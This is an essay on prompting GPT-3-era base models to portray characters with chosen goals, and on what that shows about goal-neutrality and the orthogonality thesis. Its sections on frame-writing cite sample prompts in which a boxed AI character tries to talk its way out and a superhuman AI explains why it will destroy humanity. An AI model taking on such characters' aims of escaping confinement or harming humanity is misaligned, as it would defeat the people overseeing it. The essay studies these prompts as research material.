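# Prompting GPT-3-era base language models to play characters with goals, and what it showed about goal-neutrality

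## Base models, prompts and four meanings of goal-neutrality

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that continues text, which OpenAI released in 2020. Between 2020 and 2022, people with access to GPT-3 and similar models found that they could make such a model write as a character by typing in a description of a person, a few lines of an interview or the opening of a story. The model then continued with what the character said and did. The user could also choose the character's goal, such as peace for a diplomat or the throne for a steward. Much of this was play, but it also bore on whether intelligence is compatible with any goal or brings certain goals with it, a question that philosophers of AI had until then discussed mostly in the abstract. A single network could apparently produce a character with almost any goal on request. Whether that makes the network neutral between goals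 depends on what "neutral" means and on how such a model produces text.

### How the model continues a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the notation of *Out of One, Many* (2022), a paper on using GPT-3 to simulate samples of people for social science, the model is a conditional distribution

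$$p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}$ is the text so far and $x_n$ the next token. After "Can you come", the word "home" gets a high probability and "bananas" a low one; change "come" to "eat" and the two swap. Training consists in showing the network a very large body of real text and adjusting its parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the log-loss, the sum of $-\log p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$ over that text. Nothing in the formula refers to what happens in the world after somebody reads the output.

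To get a passage instead of a single token, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation of $k$ tokens is therefore a product,

$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n+i-1}),$$

and each draw becomes part of the condition for all the later ones. If an early draw has the steward hide a knife, everything after it continues a story about a steward with a hidden knife. The next run from the same opening may give him a change of heart. A continuation is one sample out of a great many possible ones, which is easy to forget when reading a good one.

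The prompt is the text that the user supplies. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave the model every task through a prompt containing a written instruction, worked examples or both, and left its 175 billion parameters unchanged. This method is limited by the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, including both the prompt and the continuation. Since the parameters are the same for every prompt, whatever distinguishes the diplomat from the steward has to be in those 1,500 words. Once the sentence that states the goal has dropped out of the window, only the character's later words and actions still indicate the goal.

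### Why a base model does not take orders

The GPT-3 of 2020 is a base model, meaning that it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. A tuned model is a base model trained further, on chosen texts or human ratings, to follow instructions, tell stories or act as an assistant. One example is InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

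The difference shows when someone gives the models an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote a story. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, one of them about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as in an exam. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it began with another question, about what one can learn from socks.

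This behaviour is reasonable for a predictor. Writing tasks and questions often appear in lists, so another item is a likely continuation. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that if you ask GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might explain theories of gravity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the text would continue on "a random webpage".

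These examples somewhat overstate the handicap. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate it, though they did not select the outputs, and GPT-3 answered the question about the code about half the time. Prompting also closes part of the gap. Raters preferred InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that encouraged it to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

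A base model continues a line such as "You are a steward who wants the throne" as the start of a document, rather than following it as an instruction. To produce the character, the user has to write a prompt that makes the steward's own words the likely continuation. The part of the prompt that does this is the frame, which may be a description, a transcript or the opening of a story. The character is the speaker or actor in the generated text, as distinct from the network that generates it, and the stated goal is the aim that the frame gives the character.

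Tuning also complicates the question of goals. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, holds that ChatGPT, OpenAI's later assistant, is still portraying a character, a helpful and honest assistant, and that after tuning it only ever portrays that one. InstructGPT does not fit this description very well, because Ouyang and colleagues found that it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt explicitly asked for it. So tuning can give a model a tendency of its own, and it can also make the model easier to steer with a prompt. Either way, a transcript from a tuned model is poor evidence about the goal-neutrality of its base model.

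### One predictor, any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question about intelligence and goals in its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a machine whose only purpose is to count the grains of sand on Boracay could still be extremely intelligent. The claim is about logical possibility, and Bostrom adds in a note that giving a superintelligent machine a goal of one's choosing may be far from easy in practice.

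Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version against people who think that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. He claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complicated to use. One of his arguments looks in hindsight like what people later tried with GPT-3. It describes a computer outside the universe, with unlimited power and a decent grasp of physics, that predicts how events will go. The computer advises an obedient agent inside the universe that has some measurable goal, and together they pursue that goal extremely well. Because all the intelligence is in the computer and the goal comes from outside it, one can swap the goal for another without changing the computer.

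GPT-3 offered a crude version of this that people could run. Much human writing describes people pursuing goals, and to predict it well, a model has to predict what a person with a given goal would say or do next. A user can therefore describe a person with a goal and sample a continuation, which serves as a proposed next step. If someone carries out the step, adds the result to the prompt and samples again, the loop as a whole behaves something like an agent, and the user can change its goal by changing a sentence. The likeness to Armstrong's machine is limited, though. His predictor works out what would happen if the agent took a given action, whereas GPT-3 predicts what text comes next, and people in texts often pursue their goals badly.

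In July 2020 the philosophy site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a set of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. In one of them, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 does not look much like an agent. It did not seem to him to have goals or preferences beyond completing text, and he compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". He also suggested that it might be an engine that drives many agents, in which case those systems are what should be assessed for agency. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a very simple example in the same collection. When the prompt introduces Sarah, who likes science, the model has her speak well of it, and when the prompt introduces Bob, who thinks science is all nonsense, the model has him disparage it. Askell explained that because many different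 people wrote the training text, the model has no single identity or set of beliefs that holds across contexts. Two years later, Janus's essay *Simulators* built a general account on the same distinction between the model and its characters, including a "prediction orthogonality thesis" about the goals that a predictor's characters can have.

### What "neutral" could mean

Even if Chalmers's comparison to a chameleon is right, the model might still have a default character, or play some characters better than others. "Goal-neutral" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

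The weakest meaning is *range*, which is that the model can portray characters with widely different goals. Examples are the right kind of evidence for this, because the claim is only that such portrayals exist. A convincing steward and a convincing diplomat both count in its favour, and it matters little if the user threw away nine bad continuations to get each one. A failure counts for less than a success, since a different frame might have worked.

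*No default* means that the model does not favour some goals over others when the frame leaves the goal open. This is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires many samples from each such frame and a count of all of them, and discarding any continuations ruins the evidence. Annette Zimmermann, who edited *Philosophers On GPT-3*, cites a result of roughly this kind from Brown and colleagues. After openings such as "He was very…" and "She would be described as…", the words that GPT-3 favoured differed by gender, with "lazy" and "eccentric" among those for men and "bubbly" and "petite" among those for women. These are descriptions, not goals, but it would be odd if goals showed no similar skew, since a good predictor of human writing ought to reproduce its skews. It is also unclear what having no default would look like, because nobody has a list of all possible goals over which the counts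 should come out even.

A model can easily have range and still have a default goal. Suppose that when the prompt gives a mayor the goal of building a harbour, banning cars or ruining her rival, the model reliably writes a mayor who works for that goal, but when the prompt gives no goal, she wants to be re-elected in ninety of a hundred continuations. A user who always states a goal would never notice this default.

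*Equal skill* means that characters are equally competent whatever their goal. Testing this requires a task with a score and characters who want opposite outcomes. Some goals are harder than others, and a fair test has to allow for that. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis, as given in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, makes the same allowance, since it holds that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. The frame can also change a character's competence without changing the goal. Alexander retells a story from Janus about a user who asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. A comparison between goals therefore needs frames that match in everything else, especially in how clever the character is supposed to be. Even matched frames may not be enough, because goals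 and competence are correlated in fiction. As Janus points out in *Simulators*, the ambitious villain who fails because of an oversight is a predictable narrative pattern, and a model that has learned it may well give villains worse plans.

*No goal of its own* is the claim that the network pursues no aim that persists across the characters it portrays. A bias toward some outcome is not enough to show such an aim. A loaded die comes up six too often, but it does not compensate if someone interferes with the throw, and the same may be true of the model with the re-elected mayors. Armstrong's informal test for having a goal is whether a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. Testing a language model this way would mean starting from many frames whose characters want incompatible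 things, looking for an outcome on which the texts keep converging, and then putting obstacles in the way to see whether they still converge on it. Janus gives a reason to expect that they would not. During training the network never generates text that becomes part of its own prompt, so training gives it no direct incentive to steer what comes later. This argument rests on how the model was trained, and it could be right even if nobody has tested the model's behavior. Transcripts of well-drawn characters, however many and varied, are little evidence either way, since a network with an aim of its own could have produced them too.

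## Choosing a model, and establishing which model answered

In 2020, anyone who wanted to try the diplomat or the steward on GPT-3 had to use somebody else's software, because OpenAI kept the model on its own servers. The most direct route was the API, a service that received text from a program and returned a continuation. OpenAI (2020) announced it on 11 June, and people had to request access. Users could choose among four sizes of base model. The largest, davinci, was the network that Brown and colleagues had described, and it is the natural candidate when people ask whether "GPT-3" is neutral between goals.

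Many others used GPT-3 through products that companies and hobbyists built on the API. AI Dungeon, a text game, sold access to a GPT-3-based model called Dragon. Project December, a chat site by the artist Jason Rohrer, let users define a character with a starting paragraph and some sample replies (Mitchell, 2022, *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*). Writing tools such as Sudowrite used GPT-3 to help write fiction. By 2022, the API also offered a tuned model, text-davinci-002, and people with enough hardware could instead download an open base model, such as GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI, OPT from Meta or BLOOM from the BigScience collaboration.

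People could share a transcript from the API or from any of these products as the work of "GPT-3". But the character's traits might come from the base model, from later training, or from changes the product made to the prompt or the output.

### What AI Dungeon did to the text

Nick Walton wrote the first AI Dungeon in 2019, as a student at Brigham Young University, using GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. According to *2019*, a chapter in the series *50 Years of Text Games*, he soon trained the model further on multiple-choice stories from the website ChooseYourStory. Players discovered that the game could also continue other kinds of text. If they typed the opening of an interview with Gandhi, it continued with Gandhi's answers. In mid-2020 Walton's company, Latitude, gave paying subscribers Dragon, a model based on GPT-3. Dragon was a tuned model from the start. Walton wrote in the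 launch announcement, AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*, that the work had included fine-tuning (further training) on AI Dungeon data.

The announcement did not mention that the first output after any custom prompt came from GPT-2, a fact that mattered more to people running experiments. On 2 August 2020 Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that this made AI Dungeon a poor test of GPT-3's abilities. Latitude had set this up to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. In the replies he added that Latitude had also tuned the model on text adventures, disabled certain tokens, trimmed unfinished sentences from the output and gave the model only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story.

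One person answered that they had paid for the premium version to get GPT-3. Walton replied that the substitution affected an extremely small number of requests and that basically the entire game ran on GPT-3. That may well be true for players, who type one opening and then hundreds of actions. But an experimenter who writes a careful frame, records the first reply, and restarts to try again gets GPT-2 every time. Another person in the thread had been seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 from AI Dungeon than from the official API.

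The other changes also affect goals. A thousand tokens, about half of GPT-3's context window, is roughly 750 words, so a goal that the player states only in the opening drops out of the input after that. Mitchell describes a "pin" command that adds chosen information to the model's input. A player could use it to keep the goal there, but a published transcript may not show what the player pinned. Walton did not list the disabled tokens, so nobody outside Latitude could tell which words a Dragon character could not say.

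### The Amalia Torres dialogue

The GPT-2 substitution explains a puzzle in Harth's (2020) *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*. Harth used Dragon to test how sensibly GPT-3 would talk about ethics. Harth framed the conversation as an interview with Amalia Torres, a friendly philanthropist and utilitarian who works against global poverty and animal suffering and gives brief, precise answers. The interviewer first asks her whether to murder someone for no reason, then whether to save a drowning child. The third question is about button A, which kills ten random people, and button B, which saves ten random children from malaria.

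Almost any moral view recommends B, so the question mainly tests whether Amalia keeps track of the facts and of what she cares about. Harth collected two sets of ten replies to it. For the first set, the conversation had developed turn by turn in the game, with the model writing Amalia's first two answers. For the second, Harth restarted the game and pasted in the whole conversation, including those two answers, as a single custom prompt. The text was identical, so the two sets of replies should have been similar.

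After the step-by-step conversation, seven of Amalia's ten replies chose B and three were non-answers, such as silence. After the pasted conversation, Harth found only five replies sensible. In one of the others, Amalia recommended pressing both buttons because the world is better off with children than without them.

Harth had regenerated Amalia's first two answers repeatedly to get good ones, so Harth repeated the exercise and kept the first answers. These were much worse. Amalia said that if the possible murder victim was in danger of dying anyway, "it might as well be from my hand", though she then advised against it. She also thought many things were more important than drowning children. When Harth then went step by step, this Amalia chose B five times and A three times, and gave two non-answers. When Harth pasted the same transcript, all ten replies opened with "(Sigh)" or "Oh", and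 most evaded the question. In one, Amalia suggested killing all the children to avoid worrying about saving them later.

Harth reported the difference without claiming to know its cause. One commenter suspected that Latitude wrapped the player's text in other material before sending it to GPT-3, and another later linked to Walton's thread. By Walton's account, GPT-2 wrote the reply to the pasted conversation, because that reply was the first output after a custom prompt. Dragon wrote the reply to the button question in the step-by-step version, because that reply was the third output. Harth had unknowingly switched models by changing how the text was entered. The experiment therefore compares GPT-2 with a tuned GPT-3, and it is unsurprising that the larger model did better.

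By Walton's account, GPT-2 wrote Amalia's first answer in each step-by-step run, including the remark about murder, because that answer was the first output after a custom prompt. Dragon wrote her later answers, so it had to continue a character that GPT-2 had already made callous or confused. This might be why Amalia chose A three times in the unselected run and never in the selected run. The samples are too small to be sure, since a gap that large between two sets of ten would arise by chance about one time in five. Harth also could not tell whether the Amalia who chose A wanted people dead or had mixed up the buttons.

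Harth concluded that one could straightforwardly replicate only the model's first reply in another person's conversation. In a custom game, GPT-3 wrote every reply except the first.

Even the replies that did come from Dragon are weak evidence of what a base model does when the frame leaves the goal open, because training on adventure stories is likely to favour the aims and endings of adventure stories. According to *2019*, some writers on ChooseYourStory noticed that the names of their own characters appeared suspiciously often in AI Dungeon's output. Below Harth's post, a player who did not say which model was running posted a story about a man who must kill monsters to make a medicine for his cursed wife. A monster kills him several times, and then the narration announces that he has lost the game and says goodbye. Text adventures end this way, but it would be an odd ending for a novel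 or a news report, which a base model has also learned to continue.

The names of the game's models are also ambiguous. Dragon later became Jurassic-2 Mid, a 17-billion-parameter model from AI21, according to *What is Dragon?* in Latitude's guidebook to the game. Latitude's *AI Models and Change Log* lists a Jurassic-2 version of Dragon under 24 August 2023. The free model, Griffin, ran on GPT-2 according to Mitchell and on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J according to Latitude's *What is Griffin?*. A transcript labelled "Dragon" or "Griffin" therefore needs a date before anyone can identify the model that produced it.

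### text-davinci-002 and the spread of outputs

People who used the API directly in 2022 could see the name of the model they had chosen, but they often did not know how OpenAI had trained it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely writer. He illustrates this with short samples, including one in which Syd eats a colleague's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine to hide it. According to a footnote, every sample came from text-davinci-002 by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so Andreas could not have picked the best of several. But text-davinci-002 was a tuned model, so the samples do not show whether the base model, davinci, would have had Syd hide what he did.

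Andreas's footnote identifies text-davinci-002 as the model of Ouyang and colleagues, who had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many people believed this at the time, including Janus, who spent months telling dozens of people that the model's odd behaviour was an effect of RLHF, and none of them objected. Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) now opens with a correction, because several credible sources told Janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. The correction applies only to the presumed cause of the behaviour Janus observed.

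Janus had observed a loss of variety, which the essay calls mode collapse. When Janus asked "Are bugs real?", davinci's answers differed widely from one sample to the next. text-davinci-002 nearly always responded that there is no one answer to this question, often with a probability above 99% on each successive token. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance, did not restore the variety, and the stock answer persisted until the text broke down into nonsense.

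The effect also appeared with a character who had a goal. Janus had text-davinci-002 continue a story written in the clipped style of the web forum 4chan. The narrator was an attorney whom LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had hired through the engineer Blake Lemoine. In repeated samples, the attorney left when the story had barely begun. Starting from a slightly later point gave almost the same ending. Someone who saw only these samples might conclude that GPT-3 cannot write a lawyer who stays interested in a client.

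Janus then edited the answers about bugs partway through and let the model continue. It usually took account of the edit and then returned to the same conclusion, once word for word. This resembles, on a very small scale, the convergence used in Armstrong's test for having a goal. Janus remarked that on such prompts text-davinci-002 looked more like a coherent goal-directed agent than like a simulator of many possible worlds, but did not claim to know what that meant. A strongly learned template would produce the same pattern without a goal. Janus had not found this behavior in the base model, davinci, even at low temperature, so it is no evidence that davinci has a goal of its own.

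It is less clear than the essay suggests how much of this comes from tuning. Researchers at Conjecture, where Janus had done the work, repeated parts of it in 2023 in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*. Readers pointed out that davinci was the wrong comparison, since OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002. The researchers then included that base model and compared how evenly each model spread its probability over numbers on four prompts. The base model did not consistently have the wider spread. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI did train with RLHF.

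They also gave the attorney's story to davinci. In six of their first ten completions the attorney left, three fell into endless repetition, and one did neither. They used a temperature of 0.3, which favours the most likely continuations and so makes repetition and stock endings more common. Still, the result suggests that the attorney's departure comes partly from the story itself, and that Janus was too quick to attribute it to tuning.

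A commenter on the follow-up objected to measuring the spread over single tokens, because a model can have many wordings available at every step and still bring every story to the same end, such as a wedding party. The spread would then be wide even though the stories did not differ in any way that matters. The objection seems right, and it is important for goals because whether a model favours some over others shows in what its characters end up trying to do. Finding that out requires reading and sorting whole continuations, which neither Janus nor the follow-up did on a large enough scale to settle the question for text-davinci-002 or its base.

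Confusion over model names made this harder. When the prompt writer Riley Goodside tweeted that GPT-3 had no idea what letters look like, he did not specify the model. Janus guessed text-davinci-002 because the replies kept recombining the same few rectangles and lines, and then got much better descriptions from that model with a prompt whose examples described each letter in a different way. Guessing a model from its style can work when the style is this distinctive, but it is much less reliable than having the model labeled.

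### What the demonstrations document

The table lists the demonstrations above and what their authors published for each. "Rejected samples" are outputs that the author generated but left out of the transcript.

| Character | Date | Interface | Likely model | Frame | Goal | Full prompt published? | Rejected samples published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker of the Book of Essence (AI Dungeon) | Mid-2020 | AI Dungeon | Dragon | Opening of a fantasy story | Find a book of magic | Yes, with a link to the whole story | No |
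| Amalia Torres, early answers selected (Harth) | 2020 | AI Dungeon, step by step | GPT-2 for her first answer, then Dragon | Description and interview | Reduce poverty and animal suffering | Yes | Not for the early answers; all ten button replies |
| Amalia Torres, first answers kept (Harth) | 2020 | AI Dungeon, step by step | GPT-2 for her first answer, then Dragon | Same | Same | Yes | One abandoned start missing; all ten button replies |
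| Amalia Torres, pasted whole (Harth) | 2020 | AI Dungeon, custom prompt | GPT-2 | Same | Same | Yes | All ten replies for each transcript |
| Syd, who took the lunch (Andreas) | 2022 | OpenAI's API | text-davinci-002 | Opening of a very short story | Keep a colleague from noticing | Yes, in bold type | None drawn; other prompts he may have tried are unknown |
| LaMDA's attorney, 2023 rerun of the story in Janus's essay | 2023 | OpenAI's API | davinci | 4chan-style story | Represent LaMDA | Yes, by link and last line | First ten completions, mostly in summary |

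Only the last row comes from an untuned GPT-3, and the character in it mostly gives up. The Book of Essence story is the most impressive, and Walton admitted that it "may be slightly cherry picked" but said its coherence was normal for Dragon. It is also unclear how much a person chose or edited in better-known pieces from 2020, such as the Guardian's essay by GPT-3 and James Yu's dialogues with it. Harth's post is the least polished item in the table but the most useful, because Harth published enough for other people to find the mistake.

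### Base models for a replication

Nobody can now rerun these prompts on the original models through OpenAI's public service, because the company shut down davinci and text-davinci-002 on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations*. It offered davinci-002 as the replacement for davinci, and OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes that model as a base model too. OpenAI later scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and a later OpenAI list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes it.

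That leaves the open base models, which a researcher can store and run again years later with the same settings. GPT-J is easy to run but about thirty times smaller than davinci, so if a steward played by GPT-J forgets that he wants the throne, one played by davinci might still have remembered. BLOOM and the largest OPT model are about davinci's size, but each needs around 350 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so running one takes several data-centre processors. None of the three is GPT-3, and each has its own training text, so agreement with an old transcript would support a claim about base models in general more than one about davinci.

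More capable base models are also available, such as the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). But unlike GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM, which all predate ChatGPT, a model from 2025 has probably been trained on chatbot conversations from the web. If its characters are helpful and agreeable whenever the frame leaves their behavior open, this may come from other companies' tuned assistants.

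## Writing a frame that yields a character with a goal

To get a character from a base model, a user writes a frame, which is the beginning of a document in which the character's words or actions come next. Suppose the character should want red buttons. Few people have written about such a goal, so the model has to get it from the frame, and a reader can easily tell whether a continuation pursues it. The frame can be a description, a transcript or a story, and this choice affects what the character does about the buttons and sometimes whether there is a character at all.

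### Description, transcript and story

A description states what the character is and wants, and stops where the character should begin:

> The following is an agent that wants to own as many red buttons as possible. This morning it

A transcript gives the character a name and a turn to speak. It might have the heading "Interview with Ada Finch, who collects red buttons and is always looking for more", then a line in which the interviewer asks what she will do today, and finally her name and a colon. In a story, the goal can come out through what she notices:

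> Ada Finch had four hundred red buttons, and it was not enough. The tailor on Mill Street kept a jar of them in his window. She crossed the road and

The description is the easiest to vary, because a user can change the goal by editing a few words. But few real documents begin this way, so the type of document is unclear. The model may go on to describe the agent's budget and inventor, as a funding proposal would, and never get to the morning.

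The transcript makes clear who speaks next, but the model will also write the interviewer's next question unless someone stops it. People in interviews mostly talk about what they want, so this frame is better for showing how a character justifies a goal than how she pursues it. In the story, Finch acts and the world responds, but the same model writes both Finch and the tailor. Whether he sells her the jar depends on what tends to happen in such stories, which usually don't let the heroine get all her buttons early on.

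In practice people often combined these frames. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a web page by tra38 last updated in May 2022, collected prompts from the period, including one tra38 wrote about Alice and Bob. Alice is an AI confined to a box and can communicate only with Bob. Her goal is to get out, and his is to keep her in. After this description the prompt becomes a transcript, in which Alice greets Bob and the model writes the rest. tra38 did not record the outcome, but the setup requires the same model to write two characters with opposing goals, often in alternate lines.

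The podcast host Spencer Greenberg used the same combination in Clearer Thinking's *An interview with an A.I* (2021). His frame introduced the conversation as the first long podcast interview with an artificial intelligence, and described GPT-3 as amazingly intelligent and its answers as wise. It ended with Greenberg thanking his guest for coming, then a speaker label that called the guest extremely advanced. He told listeners that he was deliberately steering the model towards intelligent answers. Within a few lines the character said, "I'm not just saying intelligent things. I am intelligent." The frame made this claim likely however good or bad the answers were, and the character's only answer later on the meaning of life was the number 42. Putting a goal in a description can fail in the same way, producing a character that says it loves red buttons but does nothing to get any.

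### Naming a behaviour, borrowing it or showing it

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, sorted prompts by how they convey what the user wants, regardless of the kind of document they imitate. A direct specification names or describes the behaviour, as in "translate French to English" or "wants to own as many red buttons as possible". It includes no examples or explanation of how to carry out the behaviour, so it relies on what the model has already learned. "Translate French to English" can be so short because it stands in for a list of all French sentences with their English equivalents.

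Specification by proxy uses a well-known figure or a stock situation in place of an explicit description. Someone who wants an answer to a moral question could spell out the criteria for a good answer, or could ask how Gandhi, Ayn Rand or the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would answer it. Reynolds and McDonell point out that each of these figures comes with biases and assumptions that would take paragraphs to describe.

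Conveying a character's goal by proxy, through comparison to a known character, is efficient but somewhat risky. The clause "Ada Finch was to red buttons what Captain Ahab was to the white whale" conveys obsession and a disregard for other people in few words. It also evokes the end of *Moby-Dick*, where the hunt kills Ahab. A user who wanted to know whether the model could write a competent collector has therefore made the character more likely to fail, even though the prompt doesn't mention competence.

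Describing a familiar situation can be safer than listing the traits a character should have. Suppose the user wants a discussion partner who is thorough, explains things simply and points out mistakes. Reynolds and McDonell warn that a prompt listing these three demands may well produce a comic dialogue in which the partner always says the user is wrong and grows increasingly exasperated. They recommend a conversation between a teacher and a student instead, because people already associate these traits with teachers and the text that follows is likely to reinforce them. This seems plausible, though they don't report how often either prompt fails.

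The remaining method is demonstration. In a transcript, the character's earlier answers serve as examples, and they can outweigh the description. Harth's two pasted transcripts of Amalia Torres show this by accident. The description was the same in both, but she mostly evaded the button question only when her first two answers had been callous. A user who writes the character's first lines by hand is choosing much of her personality, regardless of the heading.

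### Ruling out the other continuations

A person who reads "This morning it" has some idea of what they would write next, but the model's probabilities cover the ways anybody might have continued the text, in any context where it might have appeared. Reynolds and McDonell compare GPT-3 to "a superposition of authors" and conclude that a prompt should be inconsistent with the unwanted continuations as well as consistent with the wanted one.

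"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" gives the example of a prompt that consists of the words "Translate French to English" and a French sentence. The model often continues with another French sentence, since nothing in the prompt rules out a longer passage. It helps to add a line break, change the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English", or put the French in quotation marks, although a quoted passage could still contain a dialogue. The most reliable solution is a format in which hardly anything but a translation can follow, such as the label "French" before the sentence and the label "English" at the end of the prompt.

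Reynolds and McDonell tested several translation prompts on two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. On Curie, OpenAI's original format without examples scored 18.7, while a prompt with two labels and no character scored 33.3. A prompt describing a "masterful French translator" who flawlessly translates the phrase scored 32.9. On Babbage, the translator prompt beat the labels by 26.5 to 23.5. The test covers only one task, but it suggests that most of the gain came from making a translation the only sensible continuation, and little from describing the translator as masterful.

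Adding one worked example to the labels cut Curie's translation score from 33.3 to 27.6, and ten examples brought it back to 33.4. Reynolds and McDonell found from the output that the model had treated the single example as part of a continuous narrative and carried its subject into the next translation. A transcript with one earlier exchange could cause the same error. If Finch's only previous answer is about buttons on a wedding dress, her next one may be about the wedding.

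In many of the failures with OpenAI's format, the model wrote more French or printed worksheet-style blanks and underscores instead of attempting a translation. Reynolds and McDonell recommend that researchers report scores with and without such cases, and the same advice applies to characters with goals. Finch has failed if she asks for the jar and the tailor refuses. But if the text turns into an article on the history of buttons, Finch is no longer in it, and counting this as her failure would mistake a problem with the frame for a problem with her plan.

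A few words in the frame can rule out many unwanted continuations. One of the prompts in tra38's collection introduces a speech by Mindnet, a superhuman AI that explains why it will destroy humanity. The last sentence before the speech describes the text as "full and unedited", which makes a summary or a news report about Mindnet unlikely. For the button collector, a heading such as "Activity log, entry 212" would have a similar effect, since logs contain actions and their results and rarely include a moral.

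Longer frames can still produce characters the user didn't expect. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question, and left gaps for the model to fill. They asked what humankind should do to ensure that advanced AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. The model wrote that the expert must have thought a lot about this problem, then named Elon Musk. This surprised the narrator, who had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. In another published run of the same frame, the question was what f(f(3)) is if f(x) is x times x. The machine produced John von Neumann, but the frame didn't specify that the expert would answer, and he stared at the narrator in silence however often he was asked.

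### The frame as evidence about a document

The idea of a superposition of authors has a simple mathematical form. Let $c$ be a possible source of the prompt, meaning a kind of document together with the sort of character it contains. The probability of a continuation is then a weighted average over sources:

$$p(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_c p(\text{text}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt}).$$

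The weight $p(c\mid\text{prompt})$ is the probability that the prompt came from source $c$. The other factor is the probability that a document from source $c$ that begins with the prompt would continue with the given text.

A sentence saying that the agent wants to own as many red buttons as possible could come from an activity log, a comic sketch or a cautionary tale about greed. For each source, the table lists a weight, the chance that the agent's next step succeeds in such a document, and the probability that such a document would have a log header. The numbers are invented.

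| Source | Weight | Chance of success | Probability of a log header | Weight after the header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Comic sketch | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Cautionary tale | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

Without the header, the chance that the next step succeeds is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.49. If the user adds the header, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the header under that source, which gives 0.18, 0.03 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.25, gives the new weights in the last column. The chance of success is now 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 0.4, or about 0.68.

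The agent succeeds more often with the header because the text is now more likely to be a log. The header contains no information about buttons or how to find them, and it doesn't make the agent more skilful in any of the three kinds of document. Even with a header that made the text certain to be a log, the agent would fail one time in five, and only a frame that changed what happens inside the log could improve on that.

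The same arithmetic explains why a bad start tends to get worse. Suppose there is no header and the first step fails. Failure is more common in comedies and cautionary tales than in logs, so the weight of the log drops from 0.3 to about 0.12, and the chance that the second step succeeds falls to 0.41. Had the first step succeeded, that chance would have risen to 0.58. (This assumes that within each kind of document one step does not affect the next.) The chance falls because the text now looks more like a story about failure, even though the agent's tools and information are no worse than before.

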